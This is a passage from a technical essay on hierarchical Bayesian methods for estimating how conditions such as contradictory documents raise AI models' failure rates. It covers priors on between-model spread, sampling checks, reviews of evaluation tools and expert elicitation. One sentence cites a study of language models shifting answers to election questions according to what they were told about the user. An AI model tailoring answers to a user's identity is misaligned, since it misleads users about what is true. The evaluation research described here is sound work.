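The model deviation is how much more sensitive a model is than average on every task, and the task deviation is how much more damage the condition does on a task for every model. The interaction is what remains for a particular pair of model and task. Each part has its own variance. Statisticians call the model and task effects crossed because any model can be tested on any task. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) uses this structure to study language models that label texts. It fits terms for model, task design, their interaction and repeated runs to 252 estimates, which come from three runs of each combination of seven models and 12 designs.

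Suppose the variances are 0.05 for models, 0.15 for tasks and 0.05 for interactions, and there is enough data to know the deviations of every tested model and task. For a new model on a tested task, the model and interaction deviations are unknown, so the prediction has a variance of 0.10. For a tested model on a new task, the task and interaction deviations are unknown, so the variance is 0.20. If both are new, the variance is 0.25. The corresponding 90% ranges extend by factors of 1.7, 2.1 and 2.3 in either direction.

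These variances tell the company where to test next. Suppose it can afford four more cells and wants to know the average effect over many models and tasks. Ignoring trial noise, which is the same for either plan, the variance of the estimated average is

0.05/(number of models) + 0.15/(number of tasks) + 0.05/(models × tasks)

With four models on one task, this is 0.175. Adding four more models on the same task would reduce it only to 0.163, but running the same four models on a second task would reduce it to 0.094. The second task helps much more, although adding models to an existing test is usually easier than writing a new one.

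The answer changes if the company only wants to run model E on staff questions. The data then already include the task deviation, and the best test to run next is E on that task, followed by other models on it.

Adding trials within a cell changes none of these variances. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the same point about benchmarks graded by an AI judge. If a judge favors some systems over others, only adding judges reduces the resulting error, however many test items there are. If one judge graded every trial in the running example and tended to miss failures caused by contradictory documents, every cell would share that error, so the spread between cells would not reveal it.

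The interaction is also hard to isolate. Hardy and colleagues explain that separating a true interaction from run-to-run variation and unstable grading requires repeated runs and, ideally, repeated gradings. The binomial line of the model accounts for ordinary chance, but anything else peculiar to a cell, such as an outage on the day of the test, is counted as part of the interaction.

### Four models barely determine the spread

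So far the value of τ has been assumed. The standard way to estimate it, which Higgins and colleagues describe, starts from the complete-pooling average. The analyst divides each cell's squared distance from that average by the cell's squared standard error and adds up the results. If the four cells shared one true effect, the total would be about 3. Here it is 4.37. Dividing the excess of 1.37 by a factor that depends on the weights (10.5 here) gives a τ² of 0.13 and a τ of 0.36.

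A simpler calculation in *Hierarchical Bayes* subtracts the average squared standard error (0.33) from the variance of the observed effects (0.59), which gives a τ of 0.50. Two reasonable methods therefore give estimates of τ that differ by 40% on the same eight counts.

Neither figure means much, because a wide range of values fits the data. The observed effects are 98% as probable with a τ of 0 as with the best-fitting value, 92% as probable with a τ of 0.5, and 53% as probable with a τ of 1. A 95% interval for τ, based on the same total of 4.37, runs from 0, where all models respond identically, to about 2.8, where a typical model's odds ratio differs from the average by a factor of about 16.

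Four models are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. Even if the company knew each model's effect exactly, its estimate of τ would have a standard error of about 40% of τ. Reducing that to 20% would take about 14 models.

*The Quantification of Replicability* (2026) notes that the estimate of τ is also often exactly zero when there are few studies, and that a proper prior on τ (one whose probabilities add up to one) prevents this. A zero estimate is dangerous because it turns the analysis into complete pooling, which gives model E the narrow interval that belongs to μ.

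Higgins and colleagues proposed correcting for the uncertainty in τ by widening the interval with a t distribution that has two fewer degrees of freedom than there are studies. With τ at 0.36, the correction widens model E's 90% interval from 1.03 to 5.1 to 0.56 to 9.5. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* describes the correction as ad hoc.

Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, simulated this method and its competitors with as few as three studies. When there were few studies, the corrected interval's average coverage missed its target. Even methods with the right average coverage usually gave intervals that covered nearly all true effects, and sometimes gave intervals that covered far too few. An analyst with one dataset can't tell which kind of interval they have.

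### Choosing a prior for the spread

A Bayesian analysis averages over the plausible values of τ, weighting each by its posterior probability, instead of picking one. This requires a prior on τ, and with four cells the prior strongly influences the answer.

The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats all values of τ as equally plausible. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, recommended it as a starting point when there are at least five groups. It worked well on data about the effects of coaching programs in eight schools, but with only the first three schools, the posterior included unreasonably large values of τ.

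For such cases Gelman suggested a half-Cauchy prior, which is flat near zero and then falls off slowly. A half-Cauchy with a scale of 25 test points removed most of the unrealistic values. Gelman also advised against the inverse-gamma prior, then popular in software, because results depend heavily on its settings when τ may be near zero. *On the half-Cauchy prior for a global scale parameter* (2011) proposed the half-Cauchy as the default.

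Advice has since moved toward the half-normal prior, the right half of a bell curve centered on zero, which falls off much faster. *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018), a post on Gelman's blog, favored a half-normal with scale 1. Another post there, *You don’t need a retina specialist* (2020), answered a doctor who was combining five studies. It suggested a scale of 0.5 for yes-or-no outcomes, since a shift of 2 in the log odds is already large.

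Röver, Bender and colleagues (2020), in *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter*, worked out what these priors imply. A half-normal with scale 0.5 has a median of 0.34 and puts 5% of its probability on values above 0.98. A half-Cauchy's median equals its scale, but 5% of its probability lies above 12.7 times the scale. With a scale of 0.5, that 5% covers values of τ above 6.35, where a typical cell would differ from the average by a factor of over 500, which is implausible for the effect of contradictory documents.

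The table shows what each prior implies for model E. The calculation averages over τ and uses the normal shortcut. The last column assumes that E fails 3% of the time on consistent documents.

| Prior on τ | Median odds ratio for E | 90% interval | Upper end as a failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ fixed at 0.5 | 2.4 | 0.85 to 6.6 | 17% |
| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.98 to 5.7 | 15% |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.89 to 6.6 | 17% |
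| Half-normal, scale 1 | 2.3 | 0.70 to 8.9 | 22% |
| Uniform | 2.3 | 0.27 to 26 | 44% |

The choice of prior barely changes the median, but it does change the upper end, which is the figure a cautious company cares about. The half-Cauchy's long tail has little effect here because the four cells contain just enough information to shrink it. Under the uniform prior, 6% of the posterior probability still lies on spreads above 3, which pushes the upper end to 26.

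The data also change the half-normal prior very little. Its median for τ is 0.34 before the trials and 0.31 after them.

The prior matters less as cells accumulate. In *Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis of aggregate data on clinical events* (2025), replacing an extremely wide half-normal prior with a very narrow one narrowed the interval for the average effect by 18.4% with nine trials, but by only 5.4% with 54. Predictions for a new study are more sensitive to the prior because they depend directly on τ.

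The prior can also come from past data on spreads. In *Empirical prior distributions for treatment-by-subgroup interaction heterogeneity in random-effects meta-analysis*, Panaro, Röver and Friede (2026) collected 3,062 pooled analyses from the Cochrane database, most of them with only two to four studies. For odds ratios, they derived a half-normal prior with scale 0.4. This is close to the usual default, but it is based on data about drugs, and AI models may respond to conditions less uniformly than patients do.

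In peralice's experiment, the effects of the extra prompt line on the two versions of Claude Fable differed by about 1.8 on the log scale. Two randomly chosen cells would differ by at least that much about 1% of the time if τ were 0.5, and about 20% of the time if τ were 1. This is some evidence for a larger τ. One quick experiment can't settle the question, but it is a good reason to report the result for a prior scale of 1 next to the result for 0.5. If the company's decision is different under the two priors, it needs to test more models before it relies on the pooled estimate.

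### Several conditions at once

A deployed system usually faces several conditions at once, such as inputs that are contradictory, long and ambiguous. The second line of the model then gets a term for each condition, and perhaps an interaction term for each pair. A positive interaction means that two conditions together raise the log odds of failure by more than the sum of their separate effects. Six conditions have 15 possible pairs and ten have 45, so the model soon has too many unknowns to estimate well from a few hundred failures.

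Interactions are also harder to measure than average effects. The interaction between contradictory and long inputs is the effect of contradictions in long inputs minus their effect in short ones. If testers split their trials evenly between long and short inputs, this difference has twice the standard error of the average effect of contradictions, so estimating it as precisely takes four times as many trials.

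The solution is again shrinkage, this time toward zero. Wolbers and colleagues compare two ways of doing this for patient subgroups. The first gives a group of related terms a common Normal(0, τ) prior, with a half-normal prior on τ. The second includes all the terms in one model under a regularized horseshoe prior. This prior puts most of its probability near zero but has long tails, so it shrinks weak terms almost to zero and barely changes a few strong ones. The horseshoe prior suits the belief that the effects of most pairs of conditions add up and a few pairs interact badly.

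In the simulations, both versions had smaller errors than separate estimates in every scenario. The single large model usually had the smaller errors of the two and depended less on its prior settings, but it was slightly more biased and its intervals contained the truth less often. The lower coverage matters in safety work, where underestimating one bad interaction can do more harm than small errors on the other 44.

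Main effects aren't exchangeable, because experts usually expect some conditions to be worse than others. Shrinking all these effects toward zero would discard that knowledge.

An analyst can pool the spreads too. If testers measured eight conditions on the same four models, each condition has its own τ, and each τ is poorly determined. The analyst can assume that the eight spreads come from a common distribution and estimate its scale from all of them. Gelman did this for an agricultural experiment with nine sources of variation, and the estimates became much more precise, especially because they put less weight on implausibly high values.

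*The Quantification of Replicability* applies the same idea to gene regulation, building a prior on τ from many similar pairs of genes and regulators. A developer that tests many conditions could build such a prior for AI components from its existing results alone. This prior would be better grounded than one borrowed from medicine.

### Cells that don't fit the bell curve

The normal distribution in the third line assumes that extreme cells are very rare. Suppose the company tests another model, F, which fails 2 of 200 trials on consistent documents and 60 of 200 on contradictory ones. Its data alone give an odds ratio of 42. With μ and τ at the values used above, partial pooling would reduce that estimate to 6, although 60 failures are hard to attribute to chance.

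*Hierarchical Bayes* suggests replacing the normal distribution with a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails. With four degrees of freedom and the same μ and scale, F's estimate would be about 14. The more extreme a cell is, the less the Student-t shrinks it. The Student-t also improves the estimates for the other cells, because one extreme model inflates τ and pulls μ upward less than it would under the normal distribution.

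Five cells are too few to tell whether the tails are heavy, so heavy tails are an assumption, like the prior on τ. The analyst should fit both versions. If their estimates for model E differ, the extreme cell is worth checking before it is shrunk toward the others. Its scaffold may have a bug, or it may belong in a different pool.

### Running the model

With binomial counts and an unknown τ, the posterior has no closed-form formula. Programs such as Stan therefore approximate it with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves through the possible parameter values and visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The analyst then computes medians and intervals from a few thousand recorded values.

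Hierarchical models with few cells are hard to sample with this method. When τ is near zero, every θⱼ must lie very close to μ, so the plausible region narrows like a funnel. A step size that suits the wide part is too large for the narrow part. A discussion on the Stan forum, *Prior recommendation for scale parameters in hierarchical models too strong?*, describes samplers that become very slow far out in a heavy tail and overshoot when they are near zero. Half-normal priors help with the slowdown because they keep the sampler out of the tail.

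The usual remedy for the second is the non-centered form. Instead of sampling θⱼ directly, the program samples a standard normal variable zⱼ and calculates

θⱼ = μ + τ × zⱼ

The model is mathematically the same, but zⱼ keeps its usual range whatever the value of τ, so the funnel disappears. Günhan and colleagues use this form in their software package, MetaStan, because their data are sparse. The original form can work better when every cell has plenty of failures, and Gelman notes in a 2018 post that which form is slow depends on the data.

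The program returns an estimate even if the sampler has not explored the whole posterior, so the analyst has to check the fit. Luettgau and colleagues rate quality control for such models as highly difficult because it requires a series of convergence checks. The standard check is to run several chains from different starting points and see whether they agree. The R-hat statistic compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, and it should be very close to 1. Stan also reports divergences, which are steps where its calculation broke down. Even a few divergences near τ = 0 mean that the sampler may have missed the region where all models respond alike, which would make the estimate of τ too large.

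An analyst can also check the program against the hand calculation in the small example by fixing τ at 0.5 and using the normal shortcut and a flat prior on μ. The pooled odds ratio should be 2.37 and model C's should be 3.3.

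## What hierarchical models have shown on AI evaluation data

Most researchers who fit hierarchical models to AI evaluations pool scores, meaning how often models succeed on different tasks or benchmarks. Few pool the effects of conditions, partly because that takes trials of the same model with and without the condition. Good results from pooling scores are encouraging, but they don't establish how well the method works for effects like that of contradictory documents. Effects are usually smaller than differences between scores and harder to measure.

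### HiBayES

Luettgau and colleagues demonstrated HiBayES on three analyses, the first two of which pool scores. In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The statistical model draws the log odds of success in the two domains from a common normal distribution. It estimated success rates of 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%), close to the raw percentages. The overall score changed more. Averaging over all the questions gives about 78%, because most of them are reasoning questions, while the hierarchical estimate is about 66%, halfway between the domains. Averaging the two domain scores gives the same figure, so this benefit comes from weighting the domains equally, not from pooling.

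The second analysis compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks of 257 to 3,498 questions. GPT-4o did better on two of them according to both ordinary t-tests and the hierarchical model. On the DS-1000 coding benchmark, for instance, the hierarchical model's intervals were 47% to 53% for one AI and 34% to 40% for the other. Pooling changes the estimates little with this many questions.

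The third analysis estimates the effect of a condition, reasoning effort. Four models each attempted the 165 tasks of GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, ten times. Two of the models, o1 and o3-mini, ran at four levels of reasoning effort. More effort helped o3-mini on easy, medium and hard tasks. It helped o1 on easy and medium tasks, but on hard ones the interval for its effect included zero. Luettgau and colleagues compared three statistical models by WAIC, an estimate of how well a model would predict new data. A beta-binomial model with effort effects scored best. The null model left out reasoning effort and also used a plain binomial, so the difference between these two models' scores can't be attributed to effort alone.

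As written, however, the statistical model barely pools the effects. Each combination of AI model and difficulty level has its own average effect with its own Normal(0, 1) prior, so the results for o1 hardly influence the estimate for o3-mini, and the estimates shrink toward zero rather than toward each other. To adapt the statistical model to contradictory documents, an analyst would have to replace the separate averages with a common mean μ.

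Luettgau and colleagues say that HiBayES gives robust estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. Their evidence is the GAIA analysis, which has ten runs per task but 11,650 results in total. It shows that the method can work with little data per task when there are many tasks, but they didn't repeat the analysis on a smaller sample to see whether the estimates stayed robust.

Their half-normal prior with scale 0.1 on several of the spreads could mislead when there is little data. It does little harm with thousands of questions. But with a τ of 0.1 in the running example, model A's own 400 trials would get only 3% of the weight in its estimate, and the analysis would be close to complete pooling.

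The other is their rule for declaring two models equivalent when the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one. Suppose one model fails 5 of 100 trials and another fails 1 of 10. With flat priors, the 95% intervals are about 2% to 10% and 0.6% to 37%. The first lies inside the second, so the models would count as equivalent under this rule, although the second may fail several times as often. Comparisons pass this test more easily when there is less data. A safer approach is to calculate the posterior for the difference between the models and check whether all of it lies in a range too small to matter.

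### What happens as the data shrink

The usual alternative to a hierarchical model is the bootstrap. The analyst draws a new dataset of the same size from the observed results, with replacement, recalculates the estimate, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of these estimates measures the uncertainty in the original one. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), which concerns agents that operate software, warns that redrawing individual runs greatly understates the uncertainty. A cluster bootstrap instead redraws whole tasks with all their runs. A hierarchical bootstrap redraws tasks and then runs within each task, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes as more conservative.

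*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) compared naive confidence intervals, a bootstrap over items, a cluster bootstrap and hierarchical Bayesian models on question-answering benchmarks and an agentic benchmark, and also tested them on the agentic benchmark with less data. The first two methods ignore the grouping of the data and gave biased estimates, which could make models appear to differ when they don't. The cluster bootstrap accounts for the grouping, but its estimates shifted substantially as the amount of data changed. The hierarchical models were the most stable, and their estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap's.

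This is the most direct evidence that hierarchical models help with condition effects when data are scarce, but shrinkage makes estimates stable whether or not they are accurate. In the running example, one more or one fewer condition-off failure would move model C's own odds ratio from 7.5 to 4.9 or 15, but its partially pooled estimate, with a τ of 0.5, would stay between 3.1 and 3.3. If model C's true odds ratio is 3, pooling has removed a lot of noise. If it is 7.5, the pooled estimate is just as stable but less than half the true value.

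Comparing accuracy requires a reference value, such as the effect in a much larger set of trials. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) notes that a hierarchical model can take more computation than the bootstrap and needs priors that may be hard to elicit. However, the hierarchical model can represent correlations between tasks that the bootstrap misses.

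### One effect pooled across five tasks

The clearest example of partial pooling applied to a condition effect comes from a trial with people. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to work on five laboratory tasks with either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The outcome is success, so a risk ratio above 1 means that access to language models helped.

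Successes were too rare on most tasks for separate analyses to be very informative, so after the trial the team fitted four Bayesian models to the data from all five tasks. Two models gave each task its own independent effect, and two partially pooled the effects. In each pair, one model used task totals and the other used individual participants' data, with a term for each participant's general skill.

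They chose between the models by leave-one-out cross-validation, which gives higher scores to models that better predict each result from all the others.

| Model | Effects independent | Effects pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Totals per task | −364.9 | −362.7 |
| Individual participants | −310.8 | −309.0 |

Pooling improved the score by about 2 points, which is weak evidence in its favor, while allowing for participants' skill improved it by about 54. With only five tasks, it is hard to tell whether the effects are similar.

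The chosen model gave a risk ratio of 1.32 for completing the core sequence of three tasks, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The raw ratio was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, based on nine successes in the whole trial. Pooling moved the estimate from slight harm to modest help and made the interval much narrower. That is reasonable if the model's assumptions hold, because nine successes are weak evidence and the other results in the trial pointed to a small benefit.

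Hong and colleagues also predicted the effect on a new task of the same kind, as the company wants to do for model E. They predicted a risk ratio of 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and take the upper end as evidence against larger effects. But with so few tasks, that limit depends on the prior for the between-task spread, as model E's upper limit did.

### Models, environments and scaffolds

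Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, used a larger dataset to find out which factors decide whether an agent succeeds. They tested three models with two scaffolds in eight scientific environments, such as molecular simulation and circuit inference, over more than 25,000 runs. Most environments came in several scopes, from closely guided tasks to open-ended ones.

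They first estimated each AI model's knowledge and reasoning ability in each environment from a separate set of questions. They then fitted eight binomial models of task success that included these abilities, the scaffold, the scope and a partially pooled term for each task. The version that did best in leave-one-out prediction let the effect of each ability vary by environment and scope. In that version, the AI model's abilities accounted for 45% of the explained variance, the combination of environment and scope for 33%, and individual tasks for 21%. Scaffold and the amount of detail in the tool descriptions together accounted for less than 2%. Even with a third minor factor added, this share stayed below 4% in all eight versions, so the conclusion about scaffolds didn't depend on the choice of statistical model.

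The scaffold is the closest thing in this study to a condition. Its small share of the variance doesn't show that scaffold effects are safe to ignore, because a variance share depends on which alternatives the testers included. The two scaffolds differed mainly in how the agent expressed its actions, while the three models differed widely in ability. Hardy and colleagues found that switching scaffolds could considerably change how models ranked on some benchmarks. The statistical model that predicted best also assumes the same scaffold effect in every environment (complete pooling). Two other candidates let the effect vary, one by environment and the other by scope. They predicted less well, but they also lacked the varying ability terms, so the comparison doesn't show that scaffold effects are constant.

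The close fit also may not carry over to an untested AI model. In each combination of environment and scope, the winning statistical model uses three adjustable numbers (an intercept, a value for knowledge and a value for reasoning) to describe the averages of only three AI models. A close fit is therefore unsurprising, even though priors constrain the numbers. The leave-one-out check removed one set of results at a time but kept other results from the same AI model, so it doesn't show how well the fit would predict a fourth AI model.

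### Using pooled scores to save trials

Hierarchical models can also help testers decide when to stop. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents optstop, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that updates its estimates during an evaluation and stops testing an item, or a whole combination of model and task, once the 97% interval for the score is narrower than a chosen width. The tool can stop earlier if the interval has nearly stopped shrinking. It assumes that items within a group are exchangeable and come in random order.

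Pilditch tested the tool on nine evaluations of about 2,000 planned trials each, with a target width of 5 percentage points. It would have skipped between 57% and 97% of the trials. Scores from the shortened runs differed from the full-run scores by 0.6 points on average and by 2.2 at most. Part of the saving arises because the original plan had more trials than the target width required. For a score near 5%, a simple binomial calculation shows that about 360 trials are enough.

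A tester measuring a condition effect should stop when the interval for that effect is narrow enough, rather than when the interval for the score is. If a model fails 2% of the time, the interval for its failure rate narrows to 5 points after roughly 150 to 200 trials, with three or four failures. With so few failures, the log odds ratio would have a standard error of at least 0.5, however many trials are run in the other condition.

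Optstop has a safeguard for rare events. When the estimated score is below 1%, it treats the interval as five times wider than it is. None of the nine evaluations had a score that low, so Pilditch tested the safeguard separately. The safeguard does not apply to scores near 100%, so it would not be triggered by a model that fails 0.5% of the time if the score is its success rate. An analyst studying failures should therefore record a failure as 1 and a success as 0.

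*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) addresses a different shortage, in which testers have only a few runs per task but want to know how reliable a model will be over many uses. Suppose a model succeeds in all five runs of a task. The naive estimate gives it a 100% chance of succeeding 60 times in a row. But a model with a true success rate of 95% would pass all five runs about three times in four, and its chance of 60 straight successes is under 5%.

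The method assumes that the tasks' success rates come from a mixture of beta distributions, fits that mixture to all the tasks at once, and calculates the chance from the fitted mixture. It was checked against 80 recorded runs per task for 104 combinations of model and benchmark. With five runs per task and a horizon of 60, the average error fell from 13–15 percentage points to between 1.4 and 6.6, depending on the dataset. When the horizon was no longer than the number of runs, unbiased direct estimates were more accurate than the mixture on every dataset, so pooling helped only with extrapolation to longer horizons.

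The same method can model prompt templates instead of tasks. Each template then has its own success rate, and the fitted mixture describes how much a model's score varies with the wording. On the MMLU knowledge benchmark, with 300 graded answers, the estimated distribution of scores was off by 3.7 points on average, compared with 8.5 for a method based on item response theory that used the same answers. Across all the tests, the error was 46% lower on average. A version of the item response method that also used the prompt text did better on one of the three benchmarks and on MMLU when there were more answers.

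This measures how much scores vary across wordings, not how much a condition's effect varies. To find out whether contradictory documents hurt performance more under some wordings than others, a tester would have to run each template with and without the condition and pool the differences. Tironi and colleagues also note that their model doesn't account for question difficulty shared across templates, which matters when every template uses the same questions.

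### Sharing information without assuming similar tasks

All these methods can misestimate an unusual cell because they pull its estimate toward those of the other cells. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) presents a method that uses information from other tasks without relying on the tasks being alike. It applies when grading is expensive but a cheap substitute, such as an AI judge, is available.

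Suppose that model A answers 2,000 staff questions with contradictory documents. A judge scores all the answers and an expert grades a random 200. Prediction-powered inference estimates the failure rate as

expert's rate on the 200 + λ × (judge's rate on all 2,000 − judge's rate on the 200)

If the expert finds 6% failures and the judge finds 8% on the same 200 answers but 9% on all 2,000, then with λ = 1 the estimate is 9% + (6% − 8%) = 7%. The 200 answers seem to have been slightly easier than the rest. The judge's bias cancels because it appears in both of the judge's rates. The number λ sets how much weight the judge's scores get, and the best choice reduces the variance by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the expert's grades.

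Averaging the judge's bias over many tasks shares information between them, but it can leave errors that won't shrink even if experts grade more answers. If the judge overstates failures by 4 points on staff questions and understates them by 2 on contract review, the average bias is 1 point, and correcting by it leaves an error of 3 points on both tasks.

Emmenegger and colleagues instead use the other tasks to learn how to turn the judge's scores into better predictions of the expert's grades. They then correct these predictions with expert grades from the target task alone. If the other tasks are misleading, the predictions are poor and the interval may be wider than it could have been, but it is still valid. A second version gives more weight to local patterns when tasks differ a lot. They tested the methods on a large set of human judgments about whether language models changed their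 answers to election questions depending on what they were told about the user. Using other tasks substantially narrowed the intervals when there were few human labels.

They also proved that the gain is possible only if the relationship between the judge's scores and the true grades is nonlinear. Shifting or stretching the scores doesn't change ρ, so it adds nothing once λ is well chosen. This kind of translation can therefore help only if the judge gives graded scores, because any relabeling of yes-or-no answers is a shift and a stretch.

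This method is preferable when the question is about one tested cell, grading is the main cost, and there is reason to doubt that the cell resembles the others. It suits a company that needs a defensible failure rate for a particular system. It can't estimate model E's failure rate until experts have graded some of E's answers, and it doesn't help when the runs themselves are the main expense, as with long agentic tasks. Its intervals also rely on large-sample approximations, which are doubtful when the expert's 200 grades include only four failures. In that case, assuming that cells are related may be the only way to get a useful estimate, and the analyst has to defend that assumption.

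### Predicting the effect in a model nobody has tested

The company needs to know whether the pooled effect from other models predicts a new model's effect better than a small sample from the new model does. None of these studies tests this. The leave-one-out scores reported by Hong and colleagues and Ríos-García and colleagues measure how well new results are predicted for people or AI models already in the data. Luettgau and colleagues leave predicting one model's capabilities from those of another model by the same developer to future work.

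*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value* (2026), a study of the software around AI agents, comes closest to testing whether results from some models predict the effect in another. It estimates the average effect of a software change across several models, then recalculates the average with each model left out in turn to check whether it depends heavily on any one model. To test prediction, the analyst would also have to compare each recalculated average with the effect in the left-out model and with the estimate that a small sample from that model would have given.

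The answer depends on the between-cell spread τ, so theory alone can't settle the question. In the running example with a τ of 0.5, the pooled prediction for model E has a variance of 0.39. If E's failure rates were like model A's, about 180 trials per arm on E would give an equally precise estimate. With a τ of 0.2 it would take about 580 trials, and with a τ of 1 only about 50. The data from the four models are compatible with all three values of τ. These figures assume that E comes from the same population as the other models, which may not be true of a newer model. Tironi and colleagues cite a study in which methods that predict full benchmark scores from a few chosen questions rarely beat a simple random sample when applied to stronger models.

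A developer could run the test on old evaluation data, without new trials. It would need perhaps ten or more models with large samples under both settings of a condition. For each model in turn, the developer would hide most of the results and predict the full-sample effect in three ways: from the other models alone, from 50 or 100 of the model's own trials, and from both together. The fairest version would use only other models released before the one being predicted, since the company is in that position with model E.

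## Turning expert judgment into a prior

An analyst with few trials can also ask experts how much contradictory documents raise a model's failure rate. Their answer becomes the prior on the mean effect μ, replacing the wide default, which barely changed the results in the running example. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) cites psychology experiments in which people asked outright for a probability gave inaccurate answers. Analysts therefore use a procedure called elicitation.

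### Asking about the effect that the trials measure

Suppose an expert thinks that contradictory documents make models fail "five times as often". For a model that fails 3% of the time on consistent documents, that means failing 15% of the time on contradictory ones, an odds ratio of 5.7. For a model that fails 15% of the time on consistent documents, it means 75%, an odds ratio of 17. The analyst can avoid this ambiguity by asking for counts, such as how many of 100 questions a model would fail when the documents contradict each other if it fails 3 of them when the documents agree. The analyst then calculates the odds ratio from the answer.

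Ren, Nane and colleagues (2024) elicited multipliers for Dutch construction work by asking experts for counts (*Measuring the impacts of human and organizational factors on human errors*). They took a checking task that people get wrong about 110 times in 100,000 and asked how often people would get it wrong in 100,000 attempts if, say, the work were very complex.

The question also has to state what stays the same. Contradictory documents often come in larger sets, so an expert who remembers models failing on them may partly be remembering the effect of input length. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, found a similar error in language models that supplied priors for regression analyses. The models tended to report how the outcome varies with a feature alone, rather than the feature's effect with the others held fixed.

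Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, traced another error to the wording of a question. Language models playing panels of security experts had to estimate how much ransom companies pay when they do pay. The briefing listed the share of victims who pay (30%) and the average payment ($550,000), and four of the five panelists in each panel started from their product, $165,000. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, the GPT-5.1 panel's estimates stayed within 6% of the human experts' median.

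### From percentiles to a distribution

*Advances in Data Combination, Analysis and Collection for System Reliability Assessment* (2007) recommends asking experts for percentiles rather than standard deviations and frequently showing them what their answers imply. Ren and colleagues asked for the 5th percentile first, then the 95th, and the median last. This order discourages experts from drawing a narrow range around a first guess.

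Suppose the expert's range for the odds multiplier, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, is 2.2 to 11, with a best guess of 5. The natural logarithms of these three numbers are 0.79, 2.40 and 1.61. A normal distribution has 90% of its probability within 1.645 standard deviations of its mean, so the standard deviation is half the width of the range divided by 1.645:

(2.40 − 0.79) / (2 × 1.645) = 0.49, or about 0.5

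The prior is therefore μ ~ Normal(1.61, 0.5). The analyst now tells the expert what it implies:

- A model that fails 3% of the time on consistent documents would fail about 13% of the time on contradictory ones, with a range from 6% to 25%.
- In 200 trials with contradictory documents, that model would fail about 27 times.
- There is only a 3% chance that contradictions less than double the odds of failure.
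- There is about a 1 in 1,600 chance that contradictions reduce failures.

An expert who has seen some models handle contradictions well may find 3% too low. The analyst then asks for a new range and repeats the process until the expert accepts what the range implies.

The fit can also fail because a normal curve on the log scale is symmetric. The best guess should therefore be close to the square root of the product of the two ends of the range, here √(2.2 × 11) = 4.9. For workers who are tired or unwell, Ren and colleagues' combined estimate has a 5th percentile of 2.7, a median of 26 and a 95th percentile of 50. A symmetric fit to the two outer percentiles would put the median at 12, so this estimate needs a distribution that is skewed on the log scale.

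The phrase "best guess" is ambiguous because it could mean the most likely value or the median, which are 3.9 and 5 in the prior above. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, note that experts tend to report the most likely value. It is clearer to ask for the value that the true multiplier is equally likely to be above or below.

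Murray and colleagues also let experts choose the confidence level for their range, instead of fixing it at 90%. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes this as a way to reduce overconfidence. If the expert were only 80% sure of the range from 2.2 to 11, the analyst would divide by 1.28 instead of 1.645, and the standard deviation would be 0.63.

Finally, the analyst has to know whether the expert's range describes the average model or a single model. An expert who pictures individual models already includes the differences between them in the range, and the hierarchical model then adds those differences again, as τ, when it predicts model E. In that case, if the range implies a standard deviation of 0.5 and τ is 0.34, the standard deviation for μ should be √(0.5² − 0.34²) = 0.37.

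### Combining several experts

Suppose a second expert gives a best guess of 2 and a narrower range, 1.2 to 3.3, which makes the prior Normal(0.69, 0.3). The simplest way to combine the two experts' priors is to average their curves, which gives a median of 2.8 and a 90% range from 1.4 to 9.5. That range includes both best guesses. Multiplying the curves gives a median of 2.5 and a 90% range from 1.7 to 3.9, which excludes the first expert's best guess. Multiplication is correct only if the experts' errors are independent.

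Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited by Murray and colleagues estimated how much AI would help ransomware attackers at each step of an attack. The team averaged over the experts by picking one at random for each simulated attack and using all of that expert's estimates. This preserves the pattern in which a pessimistic expert is pessimistic about every step.

Averaging gives a poor judge as much weight as a good one. Cooke's classical model, which Ren and colleagues used, sets the weights with test questions whose answers the analyst knows and the experts don't. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every question. If an expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and the 50th, and so on. A calibration score measures how closely the expert's answers match these shares, and an information score is higher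 for narrower ranges. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and the analyst can drop experts whose calibration score is too low.

Ren and colleagues split 14 experts into two panels and tested them on ten questions taken from surveys of Australian construction in the 1980s and 1990s. The calibration scores varied much more than the information scores, so a single expert dominated the first panel. Under the weights with the best overall score, this expert alone determined the estimated effect of a bad attitude to work. Another estimate is missing because the same expert left that question blank.

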